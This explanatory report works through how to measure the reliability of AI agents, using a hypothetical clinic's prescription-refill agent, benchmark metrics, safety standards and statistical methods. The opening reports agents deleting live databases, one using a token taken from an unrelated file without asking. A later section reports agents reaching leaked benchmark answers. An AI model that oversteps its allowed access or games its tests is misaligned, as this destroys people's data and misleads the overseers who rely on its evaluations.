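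| Claude Opus 5 | Gave the live database's address as that of a disposable copy | The agent had full access to live data, and Prisma emptied the copy without a prompt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ran tests and a clean-up without checking where they pointed | The project's test address was the live address |

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such cases are failures of tools more than of agents. He wrote the post for Prisma's blog to promote a new version that has no shadow database, but his argument still fits the GPT-5.6 Sol case well, since a human engineer who ran the same tests would probably have emptied the same table. It fits the PocketOS case less well, because few engineers would take a token from an unrelated file and delete a storage volume without asking anyone.

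However much the model was to blame, a change to the surrounding system could have prevented each loss. Madden also makes a good case against relying on warnings. Some tools include the override option in the warning itself, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it.

These accounts come from the people affected, the companies involved and the press. They show what might happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents with similar access did no damage. For the clinic, they add at least three entries to the list: a test run that writes to real patients' records, a password in a file that the agent can read, and an agent trying to repair something outside its task. The usual protections are tighter permissions and separate backups, but the clinic has to know about the danger before it can choose between them.

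### Ranking the failures

A thorough analysis can list more failures than a clinic has time to address. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks agent failures by multiplying severity, probability and exposure, with categories based on a US military safety standard. Its method sends failures in the top two severity levels to a person.

Multiplying frequency by severity is convenient, but it lets many small problems equal one terrible problem. In their safety score, Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so four minor violations count the same as one severe violation. A clinic would not accept one fatal overdose in exchange for avoiding four late messages. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An average could hide the danger of an agent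 that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

A matrix avoids some of this trouble. The safety standard IEC 61508 includes an example with six categories of likelihood and four of consequence. In that example, a failure that could kill several people is acceptable as it stands only in the rarest likelihood category, while one that causes minor injuries at worst is acceptable in the three rarest.

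The clinic should also ask whether it can undo each outcome. In the PocketOS case, the answer depended on whether the deletion came through the website or the programming interface. A wrong dose in a record is easy to correct until the pharmacist dispenses it, and impossible to undo once the patient has taken it. Here is a first ranking for the refill agent, with guesses about likelihood that testing should replace:

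| Outcome | Severity | Likelihood | Can the clinic undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong drug or dose reaches a patient | High, sometimes fatal | Low | Not after the patient takes it |
| The agent renews a drug without a required blood test | High for some drugs | Low, but may affect everyone who takes the drug | Sometimes, if the clinic contacts the patient in time |
| The agent deletes or overwrites many records | High | Very low | Only with a separate backup |
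| The agent reveals one patient's details to another | Medium to high | Low | No |
| The agent refuses a valid request | Usually low, but high for drugs that patients must not stop suddenly | Fairly high | Usually, if someone notices before the medicine runs out |
| The agent asks a patient the same question twice | Very low | High | There is nothing to undo |

### How other industries set limits

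IEC 61508 assigns one of four safety integrity levels to a safety function, which is a protective action such as opening a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the function, decide how often they could tolerate it, and pick the level that reduces the first rate to the second. Suppose a tank would burst once every ten years without its valve, and the operator can tolerate one burst every 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most one in 500 times it is needed, which puts it in level 2.

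| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure each time the function is needed (needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures are easy to misquote. For example, Rabanser and colleagues describe level 4 as a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, which is the strict end of that level's range in the middle column. They also don't mention the hourly rates.

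For each level, the standard requires both a low failure rate and evidence of careful design, to guard against systematic failures. One failure in 500 tests is therefore not enough to call a language model "level 2".

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to accumulate that many hours, so engineers can't confirm the figure through flight tests alone. They have to rely partly on analysis, which can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas report that the manufacturer of a lithium-ion aircraft battery calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

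### A target for the refill agent

The clinic sets a target of at most one wrong drug or dose reaching a patient per 100,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, that permits one every 100 days, or three or four a year. The figure is invented, like the rest of the example.

The middle column of the table, where one in 100,000 would be level 4, is for functions needed no more than once a year. The refill agent works all day, so the hourly rates are a closer match. One dangerous failure in 100 days is one in 2,400 hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly 40 times the highest rate level 1 allows. The comparison is loose, since the levels apply to protective functions and the agent is the source of the danger. Still, it shows that a target that sounds extremely strict for each request can be fairly lenient over a year of requests.

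The words "reach a patient" mean that the target applies to the agent and all the checks on its work combined. If the agent wrote 100 wrong drugs or doses per 100,000 requests, the doctor, the pharmacist and any software checks would have to catch at least 99 of them. If the clinic later stopped requiring the doctor's signature, the system might no longer meet the target, even with the same agent.

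The target also has to cover all the causes on the list combined. If ten different faults could put a wrong dose in a patient's hands, each can cause only one error per million requests on average. A single misconception could cause more errors than the target allows. Suppose the agent handles every drug perfectly except one, which accounts for one request in 1,000 and which it always gets wrong. If nobody caught the errors, it would harm about one patient a day, 100 times the limit.

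The target does not cover several dangerous failures. Renewing a drug without its required blood test would not count if the drug and dose were right. Neither would deleting a database or refusing a request and leaving a patient without medicine. The clinic needs separate limits for these failures, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would pass. Testing whether the agent meets the limits is hard because the permitted failures are so rare.

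### Human error rates or a fixed limit?

The clinic could instead require the agent to make no more errors than its doctors do. This is appealing because the doctors are the real alternative to the agent. If the doctors let through ten times as many wrong doses as the target allows, and the agent would let through half as many as the doctors, then rejecting the agent for missing the target would leave more patients with wrong doses.

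The comparison is hard to make. Few clinics know how many errors their doctors make, since unnoticed errors aren't counted. People will probably check a new agent more closely, which alone could make it look worse than the doctors. The clinic would need the same reviewers to examine prescriptions from both without knowing which came from the agent.

An agent and a group of doctors can also pose different risks even if their error rates are equal. The agent applies the same misconception to every patient, whereas doctors' habits vary. Pharmacists have years of practice at spotting doctors' mistakes and may be slower to notice an unfamiliar kind of error from a machine. If the agent makes renewals cheaper, the clinic may also handle more of them, so the same error rate per request would harm more people.

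With a fixed limit, nobody has to measure the doctors or assume that their present performance is good enough. But someone still has to choose the number, and choosing it without considering the alternative can also cause harm. IEC 61508 combines its limits with a consideration of cost. Under the standard, if a risk is low enough to be allowed but too high to accept as it stands, engineers should keep reducing it until further reductions would cost too much for what they achieve.

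The clinic could reasonably settle for matching its doctors on outcomes it can undo, such as a mistaken refusal. For a wrong drug or dose, the fixed limit seems the better starting point, mainly because one fault can affect many patients before anyone notices. If careful measurement showed that the doctors themselves exceed the limit, the clinic would have good reason to reconsider it, and even more reason to find out why its existing checks miss so many errors.

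## Measuring reliability before deployment

The usual way to test an agent is to run it once on each task in a set and report the percentage it completes. This percentage does not separate random failures from systematic ones.

Two agents that both complete 90% of tasks can differ in how consistently they complete each one. An erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while a predictable agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the erratic agent will succeed on all eight attempts for only 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), but the predictable agent will do so for 90%.

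Suppose patients renew their prescriptions once a month. With the erratic agent, 28% of patients would get through a year without a failed renewal. With the predictable agent, 90% would never have a failed renewal and the other 10% would have one every month. The clinic could identify that 10% within weeks and have a person handle their requests. It couldn't do this with the erratic agent, because every patient is equally at risk.

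### Repeating each task

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, show this difference. Researchers had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, for code-writing models. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. The erratic agent has a pass@8 of almost exactly 100%, compared with 90% for the predictable agent, but its pass^8 is much lower.

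Pass@k makes sense when there is a way to identify the successful attempt, as software tests do for code. It is of little use to a clinic whose agent changes the prescription on its first attempt.

To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run the agent n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The testers then average the result over all tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds on four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and on average this method overstates reliability.

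In τ-bench, an agent for a fictional shop or airline serves a customer played by a language model. The agent must follow a written policy while using tools to read and change a database. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task on all of eight runs, was only about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

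A program grades each run by comparing the final database with the expected one and checking that the agent gave the customer the right information. This is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for instance by processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Under similar grading, the refill agent could pass without looking up a patient's blood test, as long as the blood test happened to be up to date.

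### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton team that found reliability improving more slowly than capability, use twelve metrics to assess four dimensions of reliability. They measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), handles changed conditions (robustness), predicts when it is likely to be wrong (predictability) and avoids harmful violations of its rules (safety).

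The customer-service tasks were 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and the general assistant tasks were the 165 questions in GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Besides the five ordinary runs of each task, the researchers gave each of the 15 models five rewordings of every instruction, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

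The table defines the metrics and gives the airline scores of two OpenAI models released about four months apart. The scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed | 0.80 | 0.83 |
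| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often they use each action | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of actions that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
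| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, among runs with similar confidence | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | 0.57 | 0.72 |
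| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a violation | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the runs with violations | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It uses the Brier score for predictability because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 overall with 60.3% accuracy, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 with 79.5% accuracy. The separate safety score equals 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm), where 1 − compliance is the chance of a violation and 1 − harm is its average severity.

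#### Consistency

The erratic agent would score 0.64 on outcome consistency and the predictable agent 1. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* still shows. The formula divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. But it used a variance adjusted upward for small samples, so with five runs the ratio was 1.25 whenever the results were mixed. The score was then −0.25, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded on four of five runs therefore scored the same as one that succeeded on three.

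Four readers noticed the error. The corrected formula uses the uninflated variance and divides it by 0.25, the largest value it can take:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Four successes out of five now score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The formula still tends to give scores that are too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with five runs per task, because chance makes many sets of runs look lopsided.

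The tracker's airline scores appear to come from three runs per task. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks times three), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) would give that figure. If so, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results, compared with six for GPT-5.2. A difference of one task is weak evidence of improvement.

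Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which the researchers describe as "what but not when". They were also less consistent on GAIA's open-ended questions. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. This is mildly encouraging for the clinic, because its 12-step procedure is more like the airline tasks.

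#### Robustness

Most models coped well with faults and format changes, but the fault test may have been easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software makes up to three recovery attempts before it returns an error to the agent, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of faults would remain after all three, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls.

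Rewording the instructions had more varied effects. Averaged over both benchmarks, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, which means it lost nearly a third of its accuracy when the same questions were phrased casually. The clinic should test its agent on real patient messages, including badly written ones.

#### Predictability

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to pass to a person.

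Calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.81 for calibration on the airline tasks and 0.52 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

An overconfident agent's calibration and Brier scores depend on its accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, both scores equal its accuracy. The Gemini models come close to this. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 59.0% and a Brier score of 0.60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 82.1% and 0.83. Part of the apparent gain in reliability is therefore a gain in accuracy. This strengthens the researchers' main conclusion, because reliability improved only slightly even with the accuracy gain included.

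#### Safety

Recent models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 corresponds to an average severity of 0.6, slightly above the "medium" weight of 0.5, though this is probably based on only about five runs. The categories are also lenient, because the metric counts a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as medium, while the judge's instructions describe it as high severity.

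#### What the scores leave out

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that, besides using few benchmarks, they used only one harness for each and relied on an AI judge whose reliability is uncertain. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also turned sampling off wherever they could, which may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

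A PREreview review of an earlier version objected to the equal weights, since a financial firm cares far more about harmful violations than about varying costs. It also noted that the phrasing of a question can change the confidence a model reports. Both criticisms seem right. The clinic would learn more from the individual metrics, measured on its own requests, than from the overall score.

None of the twelve metrics is a failure rate in the engineering sense. Calculating one requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and known operating conditions, and the researchers argue that general-purpose agents don't yet have these. But the refill agent has a much narrower job. Its clinic has defined a wrong drug or dose as a failure and can learn the mix of demands from past requests, so the clinic can try to estimate a rate.

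### Leaked answers and wrong answer keys

The clinic needs a test that marks failures correctly before it can count them. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA harness, it found three ways for agents to reach the answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could read, file paths showed that the task came from GAIA, and agents with web access often went straight to sites that host copies of the answers. The team removed the answer and the benchmark's name and blocked common answer sites. The team also reports that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

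The clinic could easily leak answers into its own test. If it tests the agent on last year's requests, a patient's record may already contain the doctor's decision. The test copy of the record should include only what was there when the request arrived.

Errors in the answer key are harder to notice. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon AGI had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. At worst, a flawless agent would have scored 52% on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones, although Princeton may have produced the two results at different times. Its calibration score also rose from 0.56 to 0.77, as expected, because a confident and correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

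Errors in the answer key matter more as agents get better. Suppose the clinic tests its agent on 100,000 past requests, and the key is wrong for one request in 1,000. If the agent wrote only one wrong dose, the test would report about 101 errors, and staff would have to review them all to find the real one.

A wrong answer key can also let bad work pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four ways of finding flawed airline tasks, two by hand and two with AI models. The models received the transcripts of failed runs and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Reviewing only failed runs can uncover good work that was marked wrong, but it misses any bad work that passed. Those missed errors are more dangerous for the clinic, so a pharmacist should also review a random sample of the passes.

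Graders can also give credit to an agent that does nothing. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the correct solution makes no change to the database. On these tasks, the grader gives an agent that takes no action the same score as one that handles the request correctly. The clinic would have the same problem with requests the agent should refuse, unless it also checked the agent's reason for refusing.

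Two easy checks help with such problems: a known correct solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. When *Veritas* ran the official solutions to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, 22 of 66 failed the official tests. It treated these as set-up failures in its own environment and excluded the tasks. Without that check, it might have blamed the agents for failing them.

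### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the clinic tests the refill agent, together with all the usual checks on its work, on n requests, and no wrong drug or dose gets through. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, and requests are independent, the chance of n clean requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

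(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support its target of one in 100,000, the clinic would need about 300,000 requests without a failure. At 1,000 a day, that would take 300 days. After a month without a failure, it could say only that the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000, which is ten times the target.

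One failure during the test would raise the total number of requests needed to about 474,000. To pass comfortably, the system has to be far more reliable than the clinic requires. A system that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of completing 300,000 requests without a failure. One that failed once in a million requests, a tenth of the target rate, would still have only a 74% chance.

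The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure, that the test requests resemble future ones, and that nothing important changes during the test. Running the same 1,000 requests 300 times would not be enough, because a model with a misconception about a drug not covered by those requests would pass every time. Developers often replace their models within 300 days, and the clinic can't assume that an old model's results apply to its successor.

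Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered requirements such as aviation's one failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose we know nothing about a program's failure rate and treat all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s), so the chance of another t hours is only one half. By this reasoning, 300 days without a failure would give the clinic an even chance of 300 more. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing could not establish such extreme reliability, and that other evidence, such as good development practice, was too weak to make up the difference.

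*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

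The clinic is in a better position because 300 days is at least possible. Ten clinics of the same size could accumulate those 300 days between them in a month if they used the same version of the agent and had similar patients.

### Learning about rare failures sooner

Failures too rare to appear in testing can still happen often in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models with very many users, but it also applies to a clinic that tests an AI system on 1,000 requests and then handles that many every day. Several methods need much less testing than the rule of three requires, but each relies on an extra assumption.

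#### Stress testing

Testers can concentrate on the cases where failure seems most likely. Suppose the clinic believes that wrong doses occur only with liquid medicines, which make up 1% of requests. A rate of one wrong dose in 100,000 requests would then mean one in 1,000 requests for liquids, and 3,000 requests for liquids without a wrong dose would be enough. Patients would take 300 days to send that many, so the clinic would have to write most of them itself.

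The estimate depends entirely on the belief about liquids. If the agent also confuses patients with the same name, the test will miss those errors. Stress tests are better at finding failures than at measuring how often they happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't tell us its probability. The clinic would also need to know how often real patients send such requests.

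#### Dividing the target

The clinic could instead test the agent and the checks separately against the targets worked out earlier, which are that the agent writes at most one wrong dose per 1,000 requests and the checks catch at least 99% of wrong doses. The rule of three suggests that the agent would need to handle 3,000 requests without writing a wrong dose, and the checks would need to catch all of 300 planted errors. Testing the agent would take three days.

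This assumes that the doctor and pharmacist catch the agent's real errors as often as the planted ones. They might not, because the agent will tend to make errors on confusing records, which are also likely to confuse a reviewer. Reviewers who know about the test may also pay more attention than usual. Each result has 95% confidence, so we can guarantee only about 90% confidence in the two together.

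#### Importance sampling

Statisticians often study a rare event by making it more common and then correcting for the change. With a language model, researchers can sample from an altered copy that fails more often. They count each failure in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce the same output:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ P(output from the original) / P(output from the altered copy)

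N is the number of runs, and the sum covers only the runs that fail. Suppose the altered copy writes a wrong dose in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each of those outputs is 10,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimate is 100/10,000 divided by 1,000, or one in 100,000. The clinic would get this estimate from 1,000 runs instead of hundreds of thousands.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that this method can give a wrong estimate if the altered copy rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original. If the copy often confuses units but almost never mixes up patients, 1,000 runs will probably contain no mix-ups, and the estimate will be too low. If a mix-up does appear, it may be weighted so heavily that it dominates the estimate.

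The method estimates the failure rate for one fixed prompt, so the clinic would have to repeat it for many different requests. It also requires the probability of each output, which users of commercial models often can't obtain.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than the altered copy. They pause regularly to shift effort towards the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in failure. In general, weighted ensemble methods correct for this shift by dividing a partial output's weight among its copies, so ten copies count for a tenth each. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity to choose which outputs to pursue, and report more efficient estimates on safety-related tasks. The method saves effort only if failures give some sign before they happen. It also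 requires access to the model's internals, which the clinic would have only with an open model.

#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that have not yet happened. They estimate a probability of failure for each test query, including those the model answered correctly, and then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

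They transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then extend the line to much larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 requests. The worst in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.7, which is a failure probability of about 0.2%. The worst in 100,000, which the clinic would receive about once every 100 days, would have a failure probability of about 1.7%.

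The researchers tested the method mainly on attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they create false confidence.

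Such small probabilities are hard to measure in practice. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the model's chance of producing one specific text, which takes a single calculation. The refill agent makes 12 decisions and can go wrong in many ways, so the clinic would have to run each request repeatedly. The clinic would need about three million runs to show that a single request fails less than once in a million attempts.

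Extrapolation also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test and that the worst test cases are enough to estimate how common even worse ones are. The second assumption is plausible when requests range gradually from easy to hard, but it fails if the agent always gets one rare drug wrong. If that drug accounts for one request in 5,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has an 82% chance of including none for it, and results on the other requests would not reveal the problem. To find that kind of failure, the clinic has to test the agent on every drug it prescribes, however rarely patients ask for it.

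## Estimating how failure grows with the length of the task

The clinic can learn how often the refill agent fails at its present job by testing it on past requests. The clinic may also want to know how often the agent would fail at a longer job, such as reviewing all of a patient's medicines instead of renewing one. A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. How fast failures increase depends on whether the risk stays the same as the work goes on, and the evidence on that is mixed.

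### Independent steps

The simplest model assumes that an agent has to get every step right, and that its chance of doing so is the same at each step whatever happened earlier. If that chance is p, the chance of completing n steps is:

success = pⁿ

The refill agent gets 99.9% of its steps right (an invented figure), so its success rate over 12 steps is 0.999¹², or 98.8%. About 1.2% of requests go wrong, affecting 12 patients a day.

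| Steps | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 98.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 693 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |

Many of the 12 failures would be harmless, such as filing a request in the wrong folder, but the clinic can't count on that. If it wanted errors of any kind to affect at most one request in 1,000, the agent could make only one error in about 12,000 steps.

Real steps are not independent. An agent that misreads a record at step 3 may make several related errors later in the same request. This clustering lowers the number of requests that go wrong. If each of the 12 steps fails in 0.1% of requests, the share of requests with at least one error is at most 12 × 0.1%, or 1.2%, and it would be only 0.1% if all the errors fell in the same requests. The agent may also correct some errors before they do any harm. So 1.2% is close to the worst case, as long as every step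 does succeed 99.9% of the time.

That last condition is the least likely to hold. If the clinic measured 99.9% on the first few steps, or on short test tasks, the later steps of a long run could be less reliable.

### METR's time horizons

Much of the evidence on longer tasks comes from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each AI model a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task on which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

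METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

To turn these results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rates:

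success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and s controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/s)

METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By March 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

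In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

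A clinic has little use for an agent that fails half the time, or even a fifth of the time. It would want at least a 99% horizon, which METR doesn't publish. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks would also distort the result much more, as errors in an answer key do when an agent rarely fails.

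The alternative is to estimate the 99% horizon from the 50% and 80% horizons, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

### A constant hazard rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate is the independent-steps model with minutes in place of steps, and it implies that success decays like a radioactive substance:

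success = exp(−0.693 × t/h)

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It makes the chance of success 50% when t equals h, so the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/70. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. The refill agent follows the same pattern. At 99.9% success per step, it can complete 10 steps with 99% success and 693 steps with 50%.

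Ord also turned the ratios into waiting times. When he wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the 3.6-month doubling time, the wait would be just under two years. Both figures assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve, which METR thinks likely because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

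The model fits one parameter per agent, and Ord judged that it matched METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, which fits two. He described the evidence as suggestive and called for a formal comparison. If he is right, agents probably fail at longer tasks because these contain more subtasks, any of which can cause the whole attempt to fail, and because agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

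The 80% horizons provide a rough check on whether the hazard rate is constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise. For GPT-5, the prediction is 44 minutes and METR's estimate was 25.

### A falling hazard rate

Both of those 80% horizons are shorter than a constant hazard predicts. In other words, success drops early and then declines more slowly. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machine parts wear out, can represent this with one extra number, k:

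success = exp(−0.693 × (t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1, as for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to fail at any given moment. The two horizons give a k of about 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.67 for GPT-5. Those values are probably a little low, because METR later found a calculation mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Fits to METR's full results give a k between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

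Ord also finds that human performance falls off slowly. The people METR tested succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been better at catching their own mistakes.

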